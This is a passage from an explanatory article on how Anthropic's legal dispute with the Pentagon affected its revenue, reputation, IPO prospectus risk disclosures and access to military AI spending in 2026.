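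The growth did make any given loss less damaging. If "billions" had meant $3 billion of annual revenue, Anthropic would have lost more than a fifth of its annualized revenue in February but only about 6 percent of the June figure. The forecast loss seemed to threaten the company's future when it went to court, but three months later it would have looked like a bad setback.

Publicity from the dispute probably explains some of Anthropic's growth, but probably not most of it. The New York Times wrote on May 1 that both sides had "in a manner, benefited", because Anthropic had won support in Silicon Valley and Hegseth could criticize its leaders as ideological. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store during the boycott of OpenAI. But demand for AI was already growing quickly, and the published revenue figures don't separate customers who admired Anthropic's stand from those who just wanted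 a good model.

Anthropic's own warnings to investors were gloomier than its results. In its IPO prospectus, made public in October, the company said the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported.

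Such warnings deserve some skepticism. A company about to sell shares has every reason to list whatever might go wrong, because investors can sue if it leaves out something important, and about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks. Still, the point about contract protection is plausible, since a hospital chain or a bank might reasonably ask what would happen to its service if the government moved against Anthropic again, especially after the June suspension.

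In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported from the filing that the company had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year (Mowshowitz, 2026). Growth slowed in the third quarter, though he thought it was probably picking up again. He didn't attribute the slowdown to the Pentagon. If either dispute was responsible, the timing makes the one over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the more likely cause.

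CNN warned in May that Anthropic was missing "substantial revenue", and that loss may matter more in later years. In 2025, Congress set aside a large sum for military AI and offensive cyber operations, and the companies on the Pentagon's list can compete for it. Anthropic could easily do without that money in 2026, but the loss would be bigger if military spending on AI kept growing and the company's other sales slowed.
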